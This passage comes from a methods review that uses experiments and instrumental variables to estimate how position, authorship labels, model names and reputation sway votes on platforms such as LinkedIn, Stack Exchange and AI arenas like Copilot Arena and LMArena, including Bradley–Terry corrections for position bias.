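| Outcome | OLS, effect of moving up one place | IV, effect of moving up one place |
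| --- | --- | --- |
| Click on one company's advert | +0.04 percentage points | +0.07 to +0.12 percentage points |
| Invitation to a suggested contact | +0.5 percentage points | +3.8 to +6.3 percentage points |

For the advert, the researchers prefer the lower IV estimate, which adjusts for predicted clicks. Its standard error is 0.03 points, so it does not differ clearly from the OLS estimate. The gap for invitations is much larger, which is surprising because LinkedIn puts the most promising contacts first, and this should by itself make OLS overstate the effect of position. The gap may be because people who scroll far down the list send more invitations anyway, or because the test affected invitations in some other way.

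As in the draft lottery, random assignment ensures exchangeability but not exclusion. A new ranking method that moves one item usually changes others on the page too. Suppose it moves Alice from fifth place to fourth for a viewer, Bob, and also replaces a former colleague of his with a stranger. Bob may now be more likely to invite Alice because the alternatives are worse. The estimate would attribute the extra invitation to her position, although she might have received it in fifth place too.

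Friedberg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have changed how well the suggested contacts matched each viewer. They adjust for LinkedIn's own prediction of an invitation, which barely changes the estimate. They then treat the number of suggestions a viewer saw as a second signal, which raises the estimate from 3.8 to 6.3 points. The result therefore depends heavily on how the researcher handles the tests' other effects.

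LinkedIn randomised viewers, but this does not guarantee exchangeability, because the regression compares pairs of a viewer and a suggested contact, and the test influenced which pairs appeared. If the new method shows Alice only to people likely to know her, her viewers under the two methods are no longer alike. The same can happen with adverts, since the bidding method affects who sees a company's advert.

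In the advert test, the new bidding method raised the position of 47% of the 30 most-viewed campaigns, lowered that of 10% and had no significant effect on the others. The researchers estimated effects separately for each campaign, which avoids combining opposite first stages. Their reported effects apply only to campaigns that the test moved substantially.

### How the Stack Exchange estimates compare

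The name experiment and the Stack Exchange study differ greatly on how much a plain regression overstates the effect of reputation. On the news site, a regression on ordinary logs, where everyone saw names, would have found a slope of 0.587 between recent reputation and upvotes. Only 0.163 of that came from showing the name, so the regression would have overstated the effect by a factor of 3.6. On Stack Exchange, the IV estimates for the score of past posts are 89% to 95% of the OLS estimates, which suggests that OLS barely overstates the effect. For gold badges, the IV estimates suggest that OLS understates it.

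Part of the difference may come from the sites. Stack Exchange shows the reputation score beside every answer, whereas the news site showed a username that viewers had to recognise or click on. Taylor and colleagues also measured reputation over a few days, while Dev and colleagues used an author's whole history. But it would be odd if an author's ability explained so little of the link between past and present votes on Stack Exchange. The experiment gives more reason to suspect that practice and the choice of questions inflate the Stack Exchange estimates.

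The change in how Stack Exchange broke ties shows that answers placed higher on the page gain votes even when their scores are equal, which agrees with how Dev and colleagues interpret their results. If their coefficients instead mean that lower-placed answers gain more votes, the natural experiment contradicts them. The effect sizes are not comparable, because one study measures later votes per place on the page and the other measures how two tied answers share a vote. The LinkedIn study also found larger effects with instruments than with OLS, but its instruments have their own problems, so it only weakly supports the claim that OLS generally understates position bias.

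The results for early votes match best. The experiment by Muchnik and colleagues is the closest comparison, because comments stayed in chronological order and a fake vote could not affect later votes by moving a comment. When the Stack Exchange model used plain votes, one extra early vote led to 0.36 to 0.80 more later votes, depending on the site. A 25% increase would add the same number of votes to comments that would otherwise end with scores between about 1.4 and 3.2. The average comment in the later name experiment ended with a score of about 1.1, and 25% of that is a little under 0.3 votes. This is slightly below the lowest IV estimate and much further below the OLS estimates (0.80 to 1.81), so the instruments seem to correct OLS in the right direction. However, the IV estimates treat upvotes and downvotes as having equal and opposite effects, while on the news site only fake upvotes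 had a lasting effect.

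## Experiments that show, hide or swap labels on AI responses

Researchers can show everyone the same AI response and change only what they tell evaluators about it. If they assign the label at random and every evaluator notices it, they don't need an instrument. In the notation of the arena example, Z (what the screen displayed) and S (what the voter knew) are then the same variable, so the first stage is 1 and the effect of the label is the difference in votes between the groups. An instrument is useful only when some people miss the label or work out the source without it.

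### "Human" and "AI" labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose between a text by a person and a text by an AI model. The three tasks were to pick the more readable introduction to a Wikipedia article, the better summary of a news story, and the more convincing argument. Some workers saw the texts without authorship labels, others with the correct labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and others with those labels swapped. Each task had 600 pairs of texts, and three workers voted on each pair in each condition.

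Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, randomly assigned 556 people to the same three conditions. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. For each passage, they paired the English translation with a GPT-4 version and asked which matched the style better.

The table gives the share of votes for the AI text.

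| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label advantage (ℓ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia introductions | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 |
| News summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 |
| Arguments | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 |
| Literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 |

In all four tasks the AI text did slightly better than the human one without labels, lost with true labels, and won easily when it carried the "human" label. The shift between true and swapped labels was 32 to 37 percentage points in the first three tasks and 13.7 points in the literary one. (The "over 30%" in the abstract by Zhu and colleagues is a relative change. True labels raised the human text's share of votes on the Wikipedia task from 48.8% to 64.8%, which is 16 points, or 33% of the original share.)

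The last column converts the shift into Bradley–Terry units. Let q be the AI text's advantage in quality, and ℓ the advantage of being labelled human when the other text is labelled AI. The AI text leads by q − ℓ with true labels and by q + ℓ with swapped labels. The average of the two leads is q and half their difference is ℓ, so both labellings are needed to separate q from ℓ. In the literary task, 47.8% with true labels corresponds to a lead of −0.09, and 61.5% with swapped labels to a lead of 0.47, which gives q = 0.19 and ℓ = 0.28.

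We can check this model against the group without labels. With a quality advantage of 0.19, the model predicts that the AI text wins 54.7% of unlabelled literary comparisons, and it won 55.3%. The predictions for the Wikipedia introductions and the arguments are also within two points of the actual results. For the summaries, the model predicts 59%, four points more than the AI text received.

The instructions may explain that gap. Zhu and colleagues asked the workers without labels to guess which text was human before they voted. About half guessed correctly on the other two tasks, but 57% did on summaries. If a worker's own guess sways the vote as much as a printed label would, the AI summary should receive

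0.569 × 39.2% + 0.431 × 76.5% = 55.3%

which is almost exactly the 55.0% observed. The same calculation comes within 1.3 points of the other two results. It doesn't prove that the guesses caused the votes, because workers may also have guessed that the text they liked was the human one. But asking people about authorship before they vote is a poor way to find out how they vote when they aren't thinking about it. Haverals and Martin avoided this by never mentioning AI to the group without labels.

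There are two other reasons to trust the literary experiment more. Zhu and colleagues stopped workers from taking part in more than one condition of the same task, but they don't describe assigning workers to conditions at random. Different kinds of workers could have picked up the three batches, although that alone seems unlikely to explain a shift of more than 30 points. They also paid 42 to 60 cents for tasks that typically took three or four minutes, so workers in a hurry could have voted on the label without reading much of either text.

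The literary labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", set a famous author against a named model as well as a human against a machine. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment with plain labels, but the evaluators in that repeat were all AI models. The 13.7-point effect among human evaluators may therefore partly reflect respect for Queneau.

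Swapping labels measures the difference between two labels, but a platform deciding whether to display true labels needs to compare them with no labels. In the literary experiment, the AI text lost 7.5 points when its true label was shown. HSE, a Russian university, describes an experiment that made only this comparison. Participants saw real questions, some from Stack Overflow, with answers by people or by models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They tended to prefer the AI answers when they didn't know who or what had written them, and that preference weakened considerably when they did.

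People do not always rate content lower when it is labelled as AI-written. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment, and in both, adverts did better when they disclosed that ChatGPT had written them. This seems to be partly because the disclosure attracted attention, which matters less when voters see two responses side by side.

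None of these results measures the effect of a model's name on arena votes. Both responses in an arena come from AI models, so a general prejudice against AI would cancel out of the gap between their scores, but a preference for one model's name over another's would not. Arena voters also write their own prompts and vote without pay. They may know better than a paid rater what a good answer to their question looks like, so a label would influence them less, but they may also have stronger feelings about the companies behind the models.

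### Names of models and companies

No published experiment appears to have swapped real model names on fixed responses and recorded which response people voted for. The closest is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), which gave each of 162 paid participants one of six GPT or Claude models to work with. Before starting, participants read an introduction to the model that gave either its real name or the name of a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Participants had to pass a short test on the introduction before they could continue, so they all saw the label.

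Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average if they had read about a stronger model, and 4.79 if they had read about a weaker one. After three tasks (recreating an image, writing a job enquiry and inventing funny acronyms), the gap was smaller but remained.

The groups also differed in which models they used. No label could oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model and two thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. If people notice quality at all, this difference offsets part of the label's effect, and the remaining gap understates it. Comparing participants by the name they saw would remove the problem, because the researchers paired every model with every name equally often.

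The name came with a release date and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, so the experiment can't isolate the name's effect. It also didn't hold the responses fixed. On the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more messages and shorter ones, which may have changed the responses they received. This is a smaller concern here because the finished work was about equally good whatever people had read, but it would matter on a platform where users see the models' names before writing a prompt, as in Arena's Side by Side mode.

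Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards reflect people's expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment is a good argument for hiding model names, but it doesn't support that conclusion about Arena's rankings, which already exclude votes from people who have seen the names. The experiment also measured impressions of a single model, and someone who thinks highly of a model may still vote against a bad answer from it.

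In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate GPT-4o, introduced as either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Before the debate, participants had less trust in the intentions of the chatbot labelled Chinese, though not in its competence. They changed their minds by about the same amount with either label, which suggests that a label can lower trust in a chatbot without making it less persuasive. Since both companies were invented, the experiment tests the effect of national origin and cannot measure the effect of a famous name.

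The researchers also dropped 40 of their 443 participants for failing to recall earlier parts of the experiment. This is a common way to make sure people noticed a label, but it can undo the randomisation. If people remember a surprising label more easily than a dull one, the remaining participants in the two groups are no longer alike. The alternative is to keep everyone and use random assignment as an instrument for noticing the label.

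Other comparisons with visible names provide even less evidence about the effect of those names. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They knew which model wrote each answer and chose which pair to compare. There was no blind group, so a preference for one model could come from its name or its answers.

### A rating label that could use an instrument

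One experiment on AI labels contains a possible instrument, although its researchers did not use it as one. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 British participants two versions of a fictional model, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were GPT-4o mini. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw an energy grade beside each version, a poor F for the five-star version and a good B for the three-star version. The energy grades raised the share choosing the three-star version from 4.7% to 39.3%.

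Among those who saw the grades, people who chose the three-star version were less satisfied afterwards, with a median rating of 5.33 compared with 6.00 for the others. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, because the model was the same. But participants chose their own version, and people who give up two stars to save energy may differ from the others in ways that affect both their choice and how they rate software.

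The energy grades could help separate these explanations. Let Z be whether a participant saw the grades and S whether they used the version with three stars. The first stage is 0.393 − 0.047 = 0.346, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the F-statistic is about 75. The reduced form would be the difference in average satisfaction between participants who saw the grades and those who didn't, whichever version they chose. Dividing it by 0.346 would give the effect of the lower star rating on people whom the grades persuaded to switch. The data needed for this calculation are public.

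The exclusion restriction is doubtful, however. A participant who keeps the five-star version after seeing its F grade may feel guilty and enjoy it less, while one who switches may feel pleased about saving energy. If the grades changed average satisfaction directly by only 0.1 points, the estimate would be off by 0.1 / 0.346, or 0.29 points. The sample is also small. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.3, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large placebo effect.

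A simpler design would assign the three-star and five-star versions at random, which would make an instrument unnecessary.

### Stated majorities

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested whether a stated majority would sway people recruited through Mechanical Turk and AI models of the time. Evaluators compared two answers after reading an invented statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." People followed the statistic in 47% of their judgments, and Vicuna, an early open model, did so in 81%.

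The main results include no human votes without the statistic, so it is hard to tell how much the statistic influenced people. A person who ignored it would ordinarily choose the favoured answer about half the time, and by that baseline 47% would mean no influence. Koo and colleagues instead use a chance rate of 25%, which would be right if a judgment counted only when the evaluator chose the favoured answer in both possible orders, since a random evaluator would do so a quarter of the time.

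Another of their tests comes closer to a control. It added an irrelevant remark about one of the systems, such as that it likes oranges and apples, and people favored that system's answer 35% of the time. If the two tests counted judgments in the same way, the majority opinion added about 12 percentage points to the effect of just mentioning a system.

A cleaner experiment would attach the statistic to a randomly chosen response and compare the results with votes from people who saw no statistic. If everyone read the statistic, no instrument would be needed. The experiment would still test an invented majority on prompts that the researchers chose. Arena users might trust a real tally from other users more, or trust a stranger's opinion less when the response answers their own question.

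### Telling people they chose the other response

Researchers can also give people false information after the vote. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted an older psychology experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and then explained a choice they had not made. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses 20 times. After half of these choices, participants explained their decision while looking at the response they had selected. On four occasions, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

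Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 cases. Their explanations in all 200 fell into four groups:

| What the explanation contained | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Praise too vague to match either response | 35.5% |

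One participant chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, the participant praised it as specific and accurate, even though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

The explanations suggest that people were less easily fooled than the 91% rate of undetected swaps implies. Participants clearly defended the wrong response in only about a fifth of the explanations. More often, they defended their original choice, perhaps because they remembered it and didn't reread the page. Some people also noticed the swaps without saying so, as nine participants who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. AI models sorted the explanations into groups, with a manual check, so the boundaries between the groups are approximate.

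This experiment measures how often people notice and report a wrong record of their choice. It cannot measure a bias in the vote itself, because the false information comes afterwards. Many of the preferences were probably weak, and a name or a tally could plausibly change a weak preference. False feedback could also affect later votes. Wu did not test this for AI responses, but cites an earlier experiment in which people's later choices between faces shifted towards the ones they had been told they preferred. Unlike arena voters, participants had to write explanations.

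### AI judges

AI developers often use AI models instead of people to compare responses. The label is part of the AI judge's prompt, so researchers can vary it directly without an instrument. In the literary experiment, swapping the labels shifted the choices of 13 AI judges by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as it shifted people's choices.

Other experiments swap the real model names shown to AI judges. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts and then judge all 30. The models judged the posts with no labels, with true labels, and with the names rotated in two different ways, so that every post appeared under each of the three names. This separates the effect of a name from the quality of the posts.

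As a judge, Gemini picked its own posts as the best 45% of the time without labels, 11% with its own name on them, and 51% with Claude's name on them. Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18% under Gemini's. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten topics, but the choice of topics alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, since the posts were the same each time.

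*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Eight newer models answered doctors' questions, and each model then ranked all eight answers. The researchers measured self-preference by taking the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer and subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it. On 200 questions with names hidden, models placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did. Displaying names reduced this gap by 0.094 positions (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148), to 1.15. Models evidently favour something about their own answers, such as the style, even when they see no names.

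This result doesn't contradict the large effects in the blog experiment, because the two studies measure different things. If Claude's name moved its answers up one place with every judge, including Claude, the ranking would change a lot, but Claude's self-preference would stay the same because that measure subtracts the other judges' ranks. Ansari and colleagues could check for this by comparing each model's average rank with and without names.

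The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's but hardly changed them for work labeled as its own. Mistral Large 3 raised its scores for work labeled as its own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Because AI judges differ this much, an AI judge's response to a name is a poor guide to how much the same name would sway a human voter.

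## Evidence from the logs of AI arenas

Position is the only displayed signal that AI arenas commonly randomise, so researchers can measure its average effect without an instrument by counting how often each position wins.

### Top and bottom in Copilot Arena

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers at work. Its free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code shows two code suggestions, one above the other, from two of ten AI models. The programmer presses Tab to insert the top suggestion or Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, and the extension records the choice as a vote. It reveals the models' names only after the vote. The extension puts the suggestions in random order and waits until both are ready, so a faster model's suggestion does not appear earlier.

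Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes and chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The order was random, so the suggestions in the two places were equally good on average, and moving a suggestion from the bottom to the top raised its chance of winning from 14% to 86%. This effect includes every difference between the two places, such as the keystroke. Tab, which selects the top suggestion, is easier to press than Shift+Tab and is also the usual key for accepting a suggestion.

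Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median decision took 6 seconds when users chose the top suggestion and 9 seconds when they chose the bottom one, so the researchers concluded that choosing the top one was not automatic. But 6 seconds is long enough to read one suggestion and accept it without looking at the other. Another result supports this explanation. When the two suggestions were similar, users who chose the bottom one took longer, as people would if they were comparing them, but users who chose the top one did not.

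The votes also come from a small fraction of the more than 4.5 million suggestions the extension served in the same period. If a programmer disliked the top suggestion and kept typing without reading the bottom one, that pair produced no vote. The 86% covers only the pairs from which someone accepted a suggestion.

### A position term in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model can include position as one more term. Let a and b be the scores of models A and B, and let p be the advantage of the top place:

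P(A wins from the top) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + p)))

P(A wins from the bottom) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b − p)))

If the models are equally good and the one shown on top wins 86% of the time, the position effect p is ln(0.86/0.14), or 1.8. If model A is better by 0.5, it would win 62% of the votes with no position effect. With p at 1.8, A wins 91% from the top and 21% from the bottom, which averages to 56% under random placement. A fit without the position term uses only this average, so it estimates a gap of 0.24, about half the true one.

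Randomising the order keeps position from favouring either model, but the estimated gap between the models is still compressed, because position decides many votes regardless of quality and those votes split evenly between A and B. For small gaps, the fitted gap is 4q(1 − q) times the true gap, where q is the share of votes that the favoured position wins when the models are equal.

| Votes won by the favoured place (q) | Position effect (p) | Share of a small gap recovered |
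| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 99.6% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 86% | 1.82 | 48% |

A mild position effect barely distorts the scores, but one as strong as Copilot Arena's halves the gaps between them. Chi and colleagues recorded which model was on top but fitted their leaderboard with "no intercept term". Because their outcome is whether the top model won, an intercept would have captured the position effect.

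Their published scores run from 0.07 for DeepSeek Coder to −0.15 for GPT-4o mini. By the paper's formula, this gap of 0.22 means DeepSeek Coder would win 55% of votes against GPT-4o mini. Undoing the compression gives a gap of about 0.46 and a win rate of 61%. But the scores may use a different scale. With about 2,300 votes per model, the margins of error should be about ±0.08, but the published ones are about ±0.03. Base-10 logarithms would explain the smaller margins, and *RSI Arena* (2026) uses them in a rating formula modelled on Arena's. On that scale, the win rates would be 62% before undoing the compression and 73% after.

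Compression leaves the order of the models unchanged if every model meets the same opponents equally often in both positions, but it makes the models harder to tell apart. In the example with a gap of 0.5, an arena that ignores position needs about four times as many votes as an unbiased arena to separate A from B with the same confidence. Adding the position term reduces this to about twice as many. Copilot Arena lets models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap, so compression may have produced some of its ties.

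The compression is also uneven. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry model without a position term generally cannot fit votes averaged over both orders. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and the position term p is still 1.8. The average win rates then imply a gap of 0.51 between A and B, 0.51 between B and C, and 1.17 between A and C. No three scores can match all of these gaps, because the first two add up to 1.02 rather than 1.17.

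Cai and colleagues also work out when votes can separate position from quality. If A always appears above B, and these are the only two models, the data reveal only the sum of a − b and p. Showing the pair in both orders solves this. A loop of three models can also be enough, even if no pair ever swaps places. With A above B, B above C, and A above C, the log-odds of the top model winning combine to give

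(a − b + p) + (b − c + p) − (a − c + p) = p

Cai and colleagues apply the position term to 21 AI judges, which made more than 410,000 judgments across both orders. Their model of human votes has no such term.

The example with two models simplifies real voting by assuming that position has the same effect on every user and every pair, that a user's votes are independent, and that there are no ties. In the arena votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad". *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where to place adverts in AI responses, uses a Bradley–Terry model with terms for both ties and presentation order. The tie term cancels out when the researcher compares A's chance of winning with B's, so the votes with a winner are enough to estimate the position effect. However, the model has no separate outcome for "both are bad".

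### Keeping only votes for the bottom suggestion

The top suggestion in Copilot Arena won 86% of votes, but the top place may not add the same advantage to every comparison. If 72% of votes came from people who accept the top suggestion without comparing, and the other 28% from people who compare the two fairly, the top suggestion would also win 86% of votes, because 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86.

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges predict programmers' choices, using votes from Copilot Arena among other sources. They kept only the Copilot Arena votes for the bottom suggestion, since a user may accept the top one without looking at the other.

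Whether this filter helps depends on what causes the position effect. The table below uses model A again, whose true advantage of 0.5 would give it 62% of votes in an unbiased arena. Each cell shows A's share of the votes the filter keeps and, in brackets, the advantage that a fit without a position term would estimate.

| Votes kept | Top place adds 1.8 to every comparison | 72% of votes cast without comparing |
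| --- | --- | --- |
| All votes | 56% (0.24) | 53% (0.14) |
| Votes for the bottom suggestion | 70% (0.86) | 62% (0.50) |
| Votes for the top suggestion | 54% (0.14) | 52% (0.08) |

If inattention causes the whole effect, the filter works perfectly, because only people who compared the suggestions choose the bottom one. If every user favours the top suggestion, the filter exaggerates the gap by about 70%, because a suggestion has to be clearly better to be chosen from the bottom position, and so the filter selects pairs in which the difference was large.

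Copilot Arena's logs could help show whether the top position gives a suggestion a constant advantage or many voters never look at the bottom one. Suppose the bottom suggestion is better by 2 log-odds, perhaps because the top one contains an obvious error. The bottom suggestion should win 55% of the votes if the top position adds a constant 1.8 log-odds, but only 25% if most votes come from people who never look at the bottom suggestion. The decision times suggest that inattention is at least part of the explanation.

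The filter also makes the bottom suggestion the correct answer in every case, so an AI judge that always picked it would score 100%. Mittal and colleagues guard against this by asking each judge twice, with the suggestions swapped the second time, and by reporting accuracy separately for the cases where the judge picks the same suggestion both times.

Their comparison of how much weight humans and AI judges give to features of the code, such as clarity, is harder to protect from bias. If all users favour the top position, selecting on the human vote could make the human weights up to 1.7 times too large in a regression without an intercept. With an intercept, the regression could predict every human vote perfectly from the intercept alone and would give no information about the features.

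A researcher could instead keep all the votes and add a position term, or select users by their other votes. Someone who picked the bottom suggestion in several earlier comparisons probably reads both suggestions, and keeping all of that person's later votes avoids selecting votes by their outcomes. But users cast about seven votes each on average, so few would have a long enough history.

### Left and right in chat arenas

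The position effect should be weaker in a side-by-side chat comparison than in Copilot Arena, because the voter has come to compare responses and neither response has an easier key to press.

No count of left and right wins in Arena's main text-chat votes appears to have been published. The closest figures come from *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which examines 5,103 single-turn battles from Search Arena, where the models can search the web. Models A and B each won about a third of the battles, 20.5% were ties, and voters called both responses bad in another 11.4%. If model A was on the left, as in *RSI Arena*, these figures rule out anything like the 86% in Copilot Arena, but not a mild bias. For example, if the left side won 53% of the battles with a winner, it would win 36% of all battles and the right side would win 32%, both about a third.

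Anyone can count wins by side in text chats using the 140,000 votes that Arena released in July 2025, which record whether model A or model B won. Only the first vote in each conversation should count, because after a tie the new model on each side receives the previous response from that side. If about 64% of votes have a winner, as in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, and 70% of those are first votes, about 63,000 remain. The standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points, small enough to detect a split of 50.5% to 49.5%. The researcher would first have to confirm that model A was always on the left and that the site assigned sides at random.

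Some processed versions of arena data cannot be used to test whether a response's position affects votes. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combine Arena votes with two other datasets and randomly relabel the responses A and B. They find that people choose response B almost exactly half the time, but the relabelling guarantees this however people voted.

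Few analyses of arena votes estimate a position effect. The rating formulas in *RSI Arena* and in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which studies the French arena compar:IA, adjust for style but not for the side on which a response appears. Scale AI includes an intercept, which would capture an advantage for the left-hand response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) adjusts for display position so that it does not distort the estimates for length and other features. It uses a dataset in which people scored up to four responses to the same prompt from 1 to 100.

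If the left-right split of votes in text chats is as close to even as in Search Arena, leaving out the position term hardly affects the scores. But Arena has found a left-hand advantage in the battles it inserts into direct chats, so an even split in one kind of battle does not guarantee an even split in another.

### Waiting time

Voters can also see which model is slower when responses stream onto the screen. Waiting time is a displayed signal because it is not part of the finished text, but arenas do not usually randomise it. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, and suggests that users may see a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh.

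The wait may not cause this association. Scale AI's statistical model gives each AI model its own score, which removes constant differences between fast and slow models. But the same AI model may take longer on a hard question, and its extra work may also improve the answer. Scale AI acknowledges that its statistical model may omit other causes.

Copilot Arena shows both suggestions only when the slower one is ready, so users cannot see which model caused the delay. Chi and colleagues still estimated a coefficient of −0.17 for a model's latency, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.00. If this association is real, it must have a cause other than users seeing which model was slower. Such a cause could also explain Scale AI's result, even though its coefficient has the opposite sign.

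### Later votes in the same conversation

By the second vote in an Arena conversation, the user has seen the names of the previous two models, and the new models continue from the earlier winner's response, if there was one. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compares first and later votes in data from 17 April to 25 July 2025. About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation, and one conversation had 118 votes.

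LMArena computed the models' scores from first votes alone and then from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model. It clearly raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Because later votes make up only 30% of the total, these changes understate the difference between first and later votes. A model that loses 6 points when later votes are added scores roughly 20 points lower on later votes alone than on first votes.

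LMArena also examined Gemini models' later battles in which the previous winning response also came from a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined much less from the first vote to the second in these battles than in all battles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's declined even less. LMArena suggests that Gemini models perform better when the conversation so far comes mainly from other Gemini models. The same comparison gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

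The users' tastes could produce the same pattern, because by selecting battles that follow a Gemini win, LMArena also selected users who like Gemini. Suppose half of users choose Gemini in 70% of their votes and the other half in 40%, so that it wins 55% overall. Among users who have just voted for Gemini, 64% belong to the group that likes it more. Together, the users who just voted for Gemini would choose it again in 59% of their next votes, even if the conversation so far had no effect on the new responses.

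Seeing the models' names could also affect later votes. A user who has just learned that Gemini wrote the better response may recognise a similar style in the next pair and favour it. Every later vote follows a reveal, so the logs contain no comparable group of users who reached a second vote without seeing names, and they cannot show how much of the change comes from reputation. This leaves open whether evaluation order could serve as an instrument for reputation.

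Users who continue after a vote may also have longer or harder tasks than those who stop, and a follow-up question tests different abilities from an opening one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise could simply reflect strength in long conversations, as LMArena suggests. A better comparison would use only conversations with at least two votes and compare the first with the second, which the conversation identifiers in the released data make possible. The users would be the same, but the prompts, the context and the users' knowledge of model names would still change between the votes.

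Ties can help separate the effect of context from the user's taste, because after a tie each new model continues from the response on its own side. Suppose a user declares a tie between a Gemini response on the left and a Claude response on the right, and the next pair includes a new Gemini model. If the site assigns sides at random, chance decides whether that model continues from the Gemini response or the Claude response. A researcher could compare its win rate in the two cases among users who had expressed no preference. The comparison still would not isolate the effect of the text, because the user has just seen the name "Gemini" on the left and may expect the same company's model to be there again.

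Scale AI's arena has a similar difficulty, because the comparison interrupts a chat with a model whose name the user already knows. The arena's rating formula includes a term for this model's advantage or disadvantage. The term combines the user's liking for the model, any effect of having its own earlier text in the chat, and any loyalty to its name if the user recognises its style.

First votes avoid these problems, but they give no direct evidence about reputation, because the models' names are still hidden and the logs do not record which voters recognise a model by its style.

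## Candidate instruments for arena votes and where exclusion fails

No published study appears to have used an instrumental variable to estimate how a displayed signal affects votes on an AI arena. The closest work is an instrumental-variable method by Xia and colleagues, cited in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026), for removing confounding when developers train a model to match human preferences. A researcher who wants an instrument for arena votes therefore has to list candidates and look for ways each could affect votes directly, as Dev and colleagues did with Stack Exchange.

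Arena hides models' names until after the vote, which protects its rankings but makes instruments for reputation weak. A news story may change what millions of people think of a company, but it can affect an anonymous battle only through the few voters who recognise that company's model. If an instrument also affects votes directly, the resulting error equals that direct effect divided by the first stage, so when the first stage is small, even a small direct effect can cause a large error.

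### Left or right

If a coin flip decides whether model A appears on the left or the right, it determines A's position for every voter, so the first stage is 1. The effect of position is then the difference between A's win rates on the two sides, with no need to divide by the first stage.

The same coin flip is a poor instrument for attention. Suppose moving a response from right to left raises the share of voters who read it in full from 80% to 90%, and raises its win rate from 48.5% to 51.5%. The Wald estimate is 0.03 / 0.10, so a full reading would add 30 percentage points to a response's chance of winning. But voters may also use the left-hand response as the standard for judging the other one. If that accounts for 1 of the 3 points, the estimate falls to 20. Moving a response to the left also moves its opponent to the right, where fewer people read it in full, so even the 20-point estimate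 combines the effect of reading the response in full with the effect of not reading its opponent in full.

Monotonicity is also doubtful, because someone used to reading Arabic or Hebrew may start with the right-hand response, and LMArena found prompts in over 100 languages in its 2025 data.

### Later votes in a conversation

Evaluation order might serve as an instrument for recognition because users learn two models' names after each vote. The first stage is probably weak, since the site then draws two new models. If one company makes a fifth of the models in the pool, at least one of the next two comes from that company 36% of the time, and the user still has to notice that it resembles the earlier one.

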